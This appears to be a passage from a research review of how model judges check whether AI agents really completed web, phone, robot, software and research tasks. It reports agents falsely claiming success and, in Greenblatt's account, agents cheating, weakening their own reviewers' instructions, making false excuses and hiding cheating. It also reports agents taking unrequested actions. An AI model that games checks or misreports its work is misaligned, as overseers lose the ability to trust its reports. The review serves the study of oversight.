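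The judge also accepted 95% of Claude Code's correct completions and 99% of Codex's, so its false negative rates were 0.05 and 0.01. Its false positive rates, the shares of false completion claims it accepted, were 0.30 and 0.19. Across the robot tasks, 26% of Claude Code's completion claims and 22% of Codex's were false. If the judge's error rates held for all these claims, about 10% of the Claude Code claims it accepted would be false, as would about 5% of the Codex claims it accepted.

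These error rates are favourable to the judge because they cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks, such as playing a tune, whose outcome is hard to see in a final image and on which the judge rejected many correct completions. They left out a seventh because neither agent had completed it. No single image shows whether a four-hour software build is finished, so a judge of that work has to find the relevant evidence first.

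The experiment also doesn't show why the judge did better than the worker. The judge started without the worker's history and had an explicit instruction to decide whether the task had succeeded, and either difference could have helped.

Checking individual steps made little difference to how often Claude Code claimed success after failing. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks that told it when a grasp or placement had failed. It claimed success in 14 of 16 failed episodes without the checks and in 13 of 16 with them. An agent can place each object successfully and still not complete the task.

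For software work, the judge usually has to compare a written report with a long record. Yang and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with GPT-6 Astra, using 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The simpler way was to give the model the report and the record and ask whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The other was their own detector, FaithDetector, which identifies each checkable claim, compares it with the record using the four categories of error, and returns a verdict with the evidence.

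| | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims missed | 40% | 13% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Youden's J | 0.56 | 0.85 |

One agent reported that it had built a list with infinite scrolling. FaithDetector detected that the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button, while asking the simple question revealed no clear problem. The detector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file the command normally creates, because nobody had confirmed that the file existed.

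The same model caught far more false claims when it had a procedure to follow. The comparison doesn't show which part of the procedure helped, and the team that designed the categories also labelled the claims. FaithDetector's low false-alarm rate per claim also adds up over a whole report. Reports in the test had about six claims each, so if the errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm on roughly one in eight fully accurate reports.

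### How the worker's account misleads a reviewer

Unlike the judge in the robot study, reviewers of software and research usually read the worker's description of what it did, and this can mislead them. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes months of running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult tasks, often with separate copies of the model as reviewers. He calls the underlying problem "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the worker tries to appear to have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing the task. He suspects that the main cause is how training assigns rewards on tasks that are hard to check.

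On fairly simple cases, a reviewer gave a reasonable picture of the work if it was instructed to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder cases, Greenblatt reports four recurring problems.

A main agent that launches its own reviewer sometimes writes instructions that make the review much less critical. Any system that lets the main agent set up its own checks has this risk.

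Workers' write-ups also convinced reviewers that the workers had achieved things they had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. When a reviewer did notice missing work, the worker often replied that it had run out of time, although it had no time limit, or that it had left the item for the future. Reviewers often accepted these excuses. A human user could get the worker to act with just a hint.

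The quality reviewers perceived was a surprisingly poor guide to actual progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. This error is more harmful than random noise because a developer who runs several workers in parallel and keeps the one with the best review can end up favouring the run that cheated.

Reviewers missed cheating much less often when their instructions told them to look for it and described the type. Greenblatt once asked a model to merge several attempts at a task and describe how they differed. One attempt involved blatant cheating to get a better score. The model did not mention this, and he wasted time having it tune the merged version. When he asked about cheating, it immediately said there had been some. Similarly, when workers were asked whether they had completed all their instructions, they typically admitted they had not.

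Greenblatt's account is one practitioner's experience with models that are no longer current, and it includes few counts and no controlled comparison. He chose tasks that were unusually hard to check and near the limit of what the models could do, and he expects fewer such problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. The gap between FaithDetector and the simple question fits his advice to tell a reviewer what to look for, although even the simple question asked specifically about false claims.

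Other research supports his concern about persuasive accounts. Changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions has raised judges' false positive rates. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that judges can rely on superficial signs of completion, such as confident closing language. But they also cite tests on chat answers in which fixed persuasive text that ignored the question won less than 1% of comparisons. Persuasion is probably more effective when it accompanies real but incomplete work.

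A judge could inspect the worker's output and the record of its run before reading the worker's summary, then check each claim in the summary against that evidence. The judge still needs the summary, because an overclaim is a mismatch between the summary and the evidence. The person or program running the system should also write the judge's instructions, so that the worker can't soften them.

### Whether newer models have improved

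In April, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that is very difficult to check, such as questions on which human experts often disagree.

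The problems had not disappeared by late 2026, though the year is not over. OverclaimBench covered newer Claude models than the ones Greenblatt used, and they still misled the reader in most of their incomplete reviews. In the robot study, the even newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra declared success after most of their failures. Neither study included Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so neither can show how much has changed since those models. There are some signs of progress. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks blatantly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, though he also saw it cheat more, possibly because he had moved to harder tasks. In OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that the work was incomplete in 41% of its incomplete reviews, the highest share of the 12 models.

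## How well judges read the record of a run

To contradict a false report, a judge has to find the evidence in the trajectory, which may contain hundreds of screenshots or tool calls. In one test item, the agent had to make a logo with a triangular accent. It worked for 115 steps in two graphics programs, but made the accent a pentagon. The later steps, including the recolouring and the export, follow the instruction, so a judge that doesn't check the shape has little reason to fail the run.

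*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,373 items of this kind, assembled from recordings of desktop work. The median record has 121 steps and the longest has 358. The designer of a judge has to decide how much of such a record to show it. The last screenshot is quick to check but shows only the end state. The full set of screenshots contains the evidence, but the judge may overlook it among the rest, and the designer often has to shrink the images to fit them in. The designer can also show the judge a selection of screenshots, but its quality depends on the method used to choose them.

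### Early judges of web agents

*WebVoyager* (2024) introduced a judge that many later studies use for comparison. The judge, GPT-4V, receives the task, the worker's response and the last few screenshots, and decides whether the worker completed the task. One weakness is that the response may be made up.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced WebJudge, which lists the task's key points, rates each screenshot for relevance, and then uses the highest-rated screenshots and the full list of actions to decide whether the agent completed the task. It does not use the agent's response. Its verdicts matched human judgments 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge. Agreement fell significantly as runs got longer for both the WebVoyager judge and Pan and colleagues' judge, which used only the last screenshot.

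*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges against six experts' labels for 1,302 runs by four web agents. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text description of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. A developer who used these verdicts to select training examples would have trained the agent on many failed runs.

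The handwritten checks that came with the benchmarks had the opposite problem. They passed only 55.9% of the successful runs, although their precision was 83.8%. One check rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because the check accepted only the park's name.

Some of the judges' mistakes came from trusting the worker's reasoning. One worker had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another worker repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted that too. In other cases the judge missed a detail of the instruction. A user asked a worker to buy a box of cereal. The worker only added it to the cart, but the judge described it as purchased.

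Giving judges extra input didn't reliably help. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% with the screenshot and a text description of the page.

### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, released a judge called the Universal Verifier in April 2026. They designed it to find evidence anywhere in a run, and it makes a series of smaller judgments instead of a single large one.

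The judge starts by writing a rubric from the task alone, before it sees the trajectory. In an early version, the model wrote and scored the rubric in a single request, and it tended to choose criteria that the worker had already met. An early rubric could also include unnecessary criteria. For a request to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the artists on Spotify, one required ticket details and web links that the user had never mentioned. The current instructions restrict the criteria to what the task needs. Some criteria are conditional. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are sold out, the criterion about ordinary blueberries counts only when the organic ones are unavailable.

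The judge next scores each screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. For each criterion, it keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots, and in a tie it prefers the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. The judge therefore considers every screenshot without having to weigh them all together. If a price appears only in the screenshot from step 40, the judge can still use that screenshot to check the price.

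The judge then scores the rubric twice, first from the worker's actions and text and then with the selected screenshots. If a screenshot contradicts the worker's claim, the judge goes by the screenshot. One worker reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%. The paper's abstract, which the worker had opened, gave the figure as 2.8%, and the judge caught the difference.

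A worker loses points for an early mistake only once. In one task, a worker had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for the choice, but it received credit for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth.

Nobody can list in advance everything a worker should not do, so a separate pass looks for side effects. A user asked one worker to compare two shops' delivery times for a vehicle part, and the worker also put the part in a shopping cart. The original rubric had no criterion for this.

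The judge reports process and outcome separately. The process score is the share of available points earned, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome verdict is a pass if a reasonable user would consider the task done. A worker that stops at a login page because it has no password can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The judge also lists the failures and the steps where they occurred.

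Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria required 65 model calls, 47 of them to score the screenshots.

### Results on human-labelled runs

Rosset and colleagues compared their judge with the two older judges on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. They reran the older judges on GPT-5.2, the model their own judge uses. The table shows the results for outcome verdicts.

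| Judge and model | FPR, 140 runs | FNR, 140 runs | Kappa, 140 runs | FPR, 106 runs | FNR, 106 runs | Kappa, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
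| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier has the lowest false positive rate and the highest kappa on both sets, but it rejects about three in ten successful runs.

The stronger model made the older judges stricter. Their false positive rates fell on both sets, but their false negative rates rose. WebJudge's kappa dropped from 0.44 to 0.33 on the first set and rose only from 0.26 to 0.31 on the second. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge's advantage comes from its design, not from the model.

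That conclusion is better supported on the first set than on the second. The published figures imply that about 17% of the 106 runs succeeded, which affects kappa but not Youden's J. On that set, J is 0.61 for the Universal Verifier. The WebVoyager judge scores 0.28 with GPT-4o and 0.54 with GPT-5.2, so changing the model closed most of the gap. On the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier scores 0.67, and changing the model raised the WebVoyager judge from 0.31 to 0.46, which closed less than half of the gap.

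The low success rate also makes a pass less reliable. The published scores for the 106 runs imply that more than a third of those the Universal Verifier passed were failures by the annotators' original labels.

Both sets are small. About 60 of the 140 runs had failed, so a false positive rate of 0.01 means the judge passed at most one of them. A judge with a true rate of 0.05 could easily produce the same result. On the second set, the false negative rate is calculated from fewer than 20 successful runs.

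The same team built the judge and the test, and it used agreement on the 140 runs to guide development. The 106 runs are a fairer test because outside annotators labelled them, although those annotators could see the judge's rubric as they worked. All 246 runs came from one small worker model, Fara-7B, so neither set shows how the judge would handle a stronger worker's more convincing mistakes.

The design can work with other models. With GPT-5 or o3 in place of GPT-5.2, kappa on the 140 runs was 0.72. GPT-5.2 gave the fewest false positives, partly because it was strict.

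*StructAgent* (2026) separately tested a judge in the style of WebJudge, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. The judge agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 runs (86%), with 7 false positives and 14 false negatives. The paper's false positive figure of 4.7% is a share of all 150 runs, not of the failed ones, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

### Checking the machine as well as the record

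Some evidence never appears in a screenshot. A note can be visible on screen without having been saved, and a terminal window may show only the last few lines of a long output. The hard-coded checks in *OpenComputer* read the application's state instead. They agreed with people on 97.3% of individual checklist items, compared with 92.2% for the judge. The gap was wider on whole tasks, where one wrong item can change the verdict.

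*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge read-only access to the machine after the worker has finished. Before writing the rubric, the judge explores the machine to learn where the application keeps its files and what its databases contain. It then chooses its own checks, such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database, and uses each result to decide what to check next.

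The judge marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It can use the worker's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. To mark a requirement as met, the judge needs a direct observation of something lasting, such as the contents of a saved file. To mark it as unmet, the judge needs two separate checks that agree. A run passes if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise, the judge abstains.

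Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a judge that reads the record in a single request and with a checking program that a model writes for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash.

| | AndroidWorld (phone) | OSWorld (desktop) | ScienceBoard (scientific software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, single-request judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| False positive rate, generated program | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
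| False positive rate, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| False negative rate, VeriCUA | 12.1% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Share of runs VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the runs it decided | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

The false negative rates count an abstention as a fail, so they overstate how often VeriCUA wrongly fails a successful run. When abstentions are counted separately, VeriCUA was wrong on about 4%, 9% and 6% of all runs, compared with 22%, 27% and 28% for the single-request judge. But it leaves between 18% and 30% of runs undecided. A developer who is selecting training examples can discard those runs. If the judge decides whether a four-hour job may stop, a person or another system has to decide them.

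VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the workers' false claims of completion. The worker and the judge used the same model here, so the improvement over the single-request judge came from the checks and the rules for weighing them.

VeriCUA's advantage is smaller when it has only a recording of the run. On web runs from the WebArena benchmark, it was right 82.7% of the time, against 81.3% for the best competing judge. When it can't settle a recorded run, it uses a verdict from a single reading, as it did in 23% of these cases. On a set of recordings chosen to be difficult, it scored 70.4% against 65.7%. A stronger Gemini model raised its score on that set to 73.1% but changed the two competing judges' scores by less than one point. GPT-5.2 similarly did little for WebJudge.

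The reference labels in the live tests came from the benchmarks' own checking programs, which also make mistakes. When a separate model reviewed disputed labels on recorded runs without being told which side had given which label, its verdict matched VeriCUA's in 63% of cases.

A judge can get some of the same benefit without access to the machine if the record contains more than screenshots. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes a judge that also reads the requests a web page sends as the worker uses it, which show whether a search filter took effect. This judge agreed with people on 97.0% of runs in the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, compared with 84.7% to 87.2% for versions of WebJudge. Part of the difference may come from the underlying model, because the new judge used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the WebJudge versions used older or smaller models.

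### Phone agents and the order of a ranking

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by four phone agents on tasks from six benchmarks. Two to four people labelled each run. The team combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

The best judge was Gemini 3 Flash with the simplest method, which gives the model the instruction, the list of actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. This method came first with three of the five models and was within 1.2 percentage points of first with the other two. The weakest methods were the two versions of a purpose-built one, which used either the final screen alone or a list of intermediate goals.

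This seems to conflict with Rosset and colleagues' finding that design matters more than the model. The length of the runs probably explains much of the difference. Only 12 of the 931 phone runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the simple judge nearly always saw the whole run and had little need to select evidence.

The choice of model also affected which kind of error was more common. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, 30 of them successful runs that the judges had rejected. Often the judges had relied on the last screen and missed that the worker had completed the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, of which 71 were failed runs that the judges had passed. Those judges tended to accept partly finished work or overlook a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park.

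These errors change rankings. Wang and colleagues ranked the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, once using human labels and once using each judge's verdicts. A judge's errors could move a combination by as many as 13 places. The correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.97 for the best judge and 0.69 for the worst.

Judges with similar accuracy can differ in how well they rank agents. A lenient judge running on Qwen was right 80.1% of the time and misjudged success rates by 17 points on average, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.92 with the human one. A strict judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 79.0% of the time and misjudged success rates by 15 points on average, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.69. A judge that is generous to every agent can still put them in mostly the right order. Across all 30 judges,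 accuracy and F1, a combined score that is low if either precision or recall is low, predicted how good the ranking would be, but precision alone did not.

A judge can rank agents in the wrong order if it overrates some more than others. In *AgentRewardBench*, experts found that an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of WebArena tasks and one running on Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put the rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, which ranked Qwen first. The benchmark's handwritten checks also ranked Qwen first.

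Changing the judge can change the measured gap between two agents even when their ranking stays the same. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6% and an agent running on GPT-5 a rate of 90.6%, a gap of 16.0 percentage points. The newer Universal Verifier gave them 37.9% and 71.0%, a gap of 33.1 points.

### Faults that the final reply doesn't show

Agents that work through tool calls leave a shorter record, but a judge may see only the customer's request and the final reply. On the simulated support desk, Mohammadi's reply-only judge could not detect the four types of planted fault that left the reply unchanged: a skipped check, a wrong refund, a policy look-up for an invented product and use of the wrong tool. When the same model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults.

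The judge's instructions mattered as well as its access to the record. In a follow-up, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked it only whether the reply was sound. The difference between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. It still caught every refund that was wrong or unchecked, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the worker had used the wrong tool.

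Even when the judge checked every step, it often failed to check the reply. In another fault type, the worker followed the procedure correctly but added one of four invented promises to its reply. The judge flagged one of them, an apology that offered a voucher, all eight times, but it flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply said that the worker had also cancelled a subscription, although the record didn't mention one. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A judge therefore needs a separate instruction to compare each statement in the reply with the record.

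Taking a majority vote among three verdicts tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain. All three verdicts were wrong on most of the invented promises that the vote missed.

Real faults were harder to catch than planted ones. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model do the support work in 60 further episodes, and a rule-based check found that the worker had stopped too early in 13 of them. It found no other kind of fault. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops. Often the worker looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution, which none of the planted faults imitated. The sample is small and the model is far weaker than current ones, but each record was only a few steps long.

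### Long records and small discrepancies

Lù and colleagues designed AgentHorizon to test judges on much longer runs. Annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the two instructions produces runs that look complete but don't do what the user asked. When one judge wasn't given the instruction, it passed nearly every recording, whether or not the instructions had been swapped.

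A judge given only the instruction and the last screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1% on this test, which is no better than guessing. With the list of actions but no screenshots, it reached 57.7%.

Lù and colleagues set aside 528 items that three open-weight models often got wrong. On these, they compared judges that received the whole record at once with judges that used tools to select and open parts of it.

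| Judge | How it read the record | Valid runs accepted | Mismatched runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
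| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, made almost no difference to Gemini and made Qwen worse. The software that provides the tools also matters. Qwen's balanced accuracy was 71.6% in Codex but 51.2% in OpenHands. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened 12 screenshots per run on average, about a tenth of the median record. Gemini opened 30 and did slightly worse, so performance depended on more than the number of screenshots opened.

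Length alone doesn't explain why these items were hard, since their median length was 122 steps, compared with 118 for the 683 easier items. On the easier items, GPT-5.5 with tools had a balanced accuracy of 92.6%, and Qwen without tools had 96.0%. Judges can follow a record of more than 100 steps if the discrepancy is plain enough, but they have trouble when the run looks complete and breaks a single requirement.

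The judges found side effects especially difficult to identify. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected the run and correctly named a side effect as the reason in 24% of the relevant cases, and no other judge with tools did so in more than 12%. These figures understate how many of the runs the judges rejected, because they rejected some for a different reason, but they still passed others. In one run, the worker updated a project and then announced the update in a channel for the whole staff, though the user had not asked for an announcement. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

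AgentHorizon's runs are recordings of people, so they contain no misleading reasoning from a worker and few of the loops and stalls that are common in agents' records. The judges tested are also older than the current models. The test shows how judges handle near misses, but their accuracy on ordinary agent runs could be higher or lower.

Researchers disagree on how best to present a long record to a judge. The Universal Verifier splits it by criterion. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses a judge to assess progress at every step of runs with hundreds of steps and dozens of goals. It tested many designs and chose to send the whole trajectory in one request. For phone runs, image quality mattered more than quantity. At roughly equal cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 sharper screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones.

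A judge may never receive the full record. Agent software often replaces old history with a summary, merges several actions into one entry, or shows only a subagent's final report. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) presented the same runs to judges before and after such changes, using seven models and four benchmarks. It concluded that accuracy on the original record isn't enough to show that a judge is reliable. Developers should therefore test a judge on records in the form it will receive.

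## How well judges grade software and research work

When a worker produces a program, a replicated experiment or a financial model, the judge can often try the product as well as read the record of the run. The Anthropic system that produced the music program and the video-game maker relied on a judge of this kind. The system's engineer described how the judge worked, what it missed and how much correction it needed.

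### A judge inside an application-building system

In the system Anthropic described in March 2026, a planner writes the specification before the worker and the judge begin. For the game maker, the planner listed 16 features and spread them over ten stages. The engineer told the planner to describe the product and the overall technical design but leave the details of the code open, because an early mistake in those details would spread to everything built on them.

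Before each stage, the worker proposes what it will build and how to verify the result. The judge reviews the proposal, and the two agents exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. The worker writes code only after they agree. The specification is deliberately general, so this agreement gives the judge specific behaviours to test.

At the end of the stage, the judge clicks through the running application as a user would, and tests the server's responses and the contents of the database. It then scores the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The stage fails if any score falls below its minimum, so an attractive layout can't compensate for a broken feature. The worker receives a detailed critique and tries again.

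In the music program, the judge found that clips could not be moved, the record button did not work, and users could not split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge. The judge's feedback was less useful on musical taste because Claude can't hear.

At first, the judge tested superficially and excused real faults. The engineer read its logs, looked for decisions they disagreed with, and changed the prompt to correct them. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, but the judge still missed small layout problems and awkward interactions. The engineer's own judgment was the only standard, and the post gives no error rate.

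The engineer also gave the game-maker request to a single agent with no planner or judge. The result looked plausible, but the characters did not respond to the controls. In the three-agent system's version, a player could move a character and play, although one wall was too high to jump over. That version cost more than 20 times as much. This uncontrolled comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the judge, because each system was run only once and the two runs also differed in planning and staging.

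The judge is worth its cost only on tasks that are hard for the worker, so a developer has to reconsider using one each time the worker's model changes. With Claude Opus 4.5, the judge caught meaningful faults throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work reliably on its own, so the engineer removed the stages and moved the judge to the end.

### Checking research and software against a rubric

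Other researchers have measured accuracy by having people and a judge grade the same work against the same rubric. *PaperBench* (2025) did this for agents that try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. The benchmark's developers spent several weeks per paper working with one of its authors to divide its contributions into smaller and smaller requirements. This produced 8,316 individual requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

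The judge grades one requirement at a time. It ranks the submitted files by relevance, reads the top ten together with the paper and the rubric, and decides whether the submission meets the requirement. To test it, the developers graded replications of five papers by hand. Random guessing had an F1 score of 0.49 on this test.

| Judge model | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
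| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

These models are now old, and five papers are a small sample. The replications were either new or modified from the original authors' code, so they may not contain the mistakes agents typically make.

Later judges have scored higher, though on different tasks. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), judges answered yes-or-no questions about written research plans, and GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937. A plan is easier to check than a replication because the judge has no code to run. All the judges in *Idea2Plan* were lenient, with more false positives than false negatives.

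*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared two judges that ranked replication attempts, both using GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One had a rubric written for each task, while the other had the same general prompt for every task, modelled on the instructions given to human participants. The judge with rubrics matched human rankings better, although its rankings differed from theirs on several tasks. It also ranked attempts more consistently than the people did.

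*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports close agreement between model judges and people on a broader range of office and technical work. Its 842 tasks are based on skills, written procedures that an agent can load for a particular kind of work, such as checking citations. The grading criteria cover both the finished files and the process, such as whether the agent verified its result. An agent running on GPT-5.5 drafted the criteria by comparing a run that used the skill with one that did not. Two experts then split compound criteria, removed superficial ones and rewrote vague ones with explicit conditions for passing.

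The judge is also an agent running on GPT-5.5, and it inspects the trajectory and the final files. Li and colleagues ran it twice on 50 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out and compared its verdicts with human judgments on 941 decisions. The two runs disagreed with the humans on 3.6% and 3.4% of decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. They disagreed with each other on 3.3%, nearly as often as they disagreed with the humans.

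Small error rates add up when a task counts as complete only if it meets every criterion. The median task has eight criteria for the finished work. At a disagreement rate of 3.6% per criterion, about a quarter of such tasks would contain at least one disagreement, assuming errors are independent. Many of these errors cancelled out in the totals. When Opus 4.8 had access to the skill, its rate of full completion was 54% according to the human verdicts, and 52% and 56% according to the two judge runs.

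When Li and colleagues regraded the work of three models with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models' ranking stayed the same, but Opus 4.8's rate of full completion fell from 52% to 30%. The average share of criteria it met fell only from 82% to 78%. Human graders put its full-completion rate at 54%, so Sonnet 5.5 seems too strict. The 96% agreement therefore applies to one judge grading one worker, and that judge uses the same model that drafted the criteria.

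### Where judges go wrong on individual criteria

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labelled decisions. About two thirds concerned research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the rest concerned coding trajectories averaging 49,400 tokens.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
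|---|---|---|
| Best judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| Its balanced accuracy | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Balanced accuracy of human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the annotators, whose labels the team scored against the final agreed ones. But the team had first removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to check from the available evidence. Judges and people would probably both do worse on a hastily written rubric.

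Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of mistake. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. In a simplified example, the criterion required an assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to paste a secret key but cited the hidden rule as its reason, and the judge passed it because it had kept the key secret. In other cases, a judge added a requirement that was not in the rubric, such as a particular wording.

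Judges with similar accuracy often made these mistakes on different items. The errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on coding. A judge that was strict on one kind of work wasn't always strict on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it tended to treat optional conditions as compulsory, but more permissive on reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive on coding but strict about facts and formatting in reports.

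Checking several criteria in one request saves money but can reduce accuracy. On coding trajectories, every model the team tested this way did worse with four or five criteria per request, often by ten percentage points or more. On the shorter reports, the changes were small and mixed. A majority vote over several verdicts helped, mainly on coding, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from three votes on the simulated support desk. Voting reduces random errors, so it can't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

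For the same reason, consistent verdicts are weak evidence of accuracy, as with Im's customer-service judge. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same answers about software projects five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria, but that figure doesn't measure how many verdicts were right.

### Professional documents and spreadsheets

Reports, slides and spreadsheets are harder to test automatically than code, and expert review is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, an expert took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of work. The developers also built an automated grader that decides which of two pieces is better overall. It agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The developers do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

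Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, used detailed rubrics instead of an overall preference. Their 200 tasks require an agent to combine information from sources such as blueprints, circuit diagrams and X-rays, and usually to produce a finished file. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the task and writing the rubric, which has 71 criteria on average. The judge, an agent running on GPT-6 Luna, views the pages as images and runs code to inspect details such as spreadsheet formulas. It doesn't receive the task's source files, because each criterion already states the expected value or property.

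On 50 pieces of work, the judge agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. The experts, who unlike the judge saw the source files, agreed with each other on 99.8%. Singh and colleagues describe the judge's result as 96.4% of the human level, but the judge disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of criteria, while the experts disagreed with each other on only 0.2%. The test covered only the more heavily weighted criteria.

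*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on both planted and real faults. Agents built financial models from scratch, and experts estimated that the hardest would take an experienced person 33 hours. A program checked 20 of the 129 criteria, including whether the final numbers were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the other 109, including whether the row labels were clear.

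For each of those 109 criteria, the team prepared one workbook that met it and one that clearly broke it. Over three runs, the judge missed 3.4% of the planted faults. Experts then graded 12 real attempts, and the judge agreed with them on 96.4% of 1,152 decisions but missed 11.1% of the real faults. The published figures imply that it missed about 25 of about 220. The 12 attempts are a small sample, but the result supports the earlier concern that planted faults are easier to catch than agents' own mistakes.

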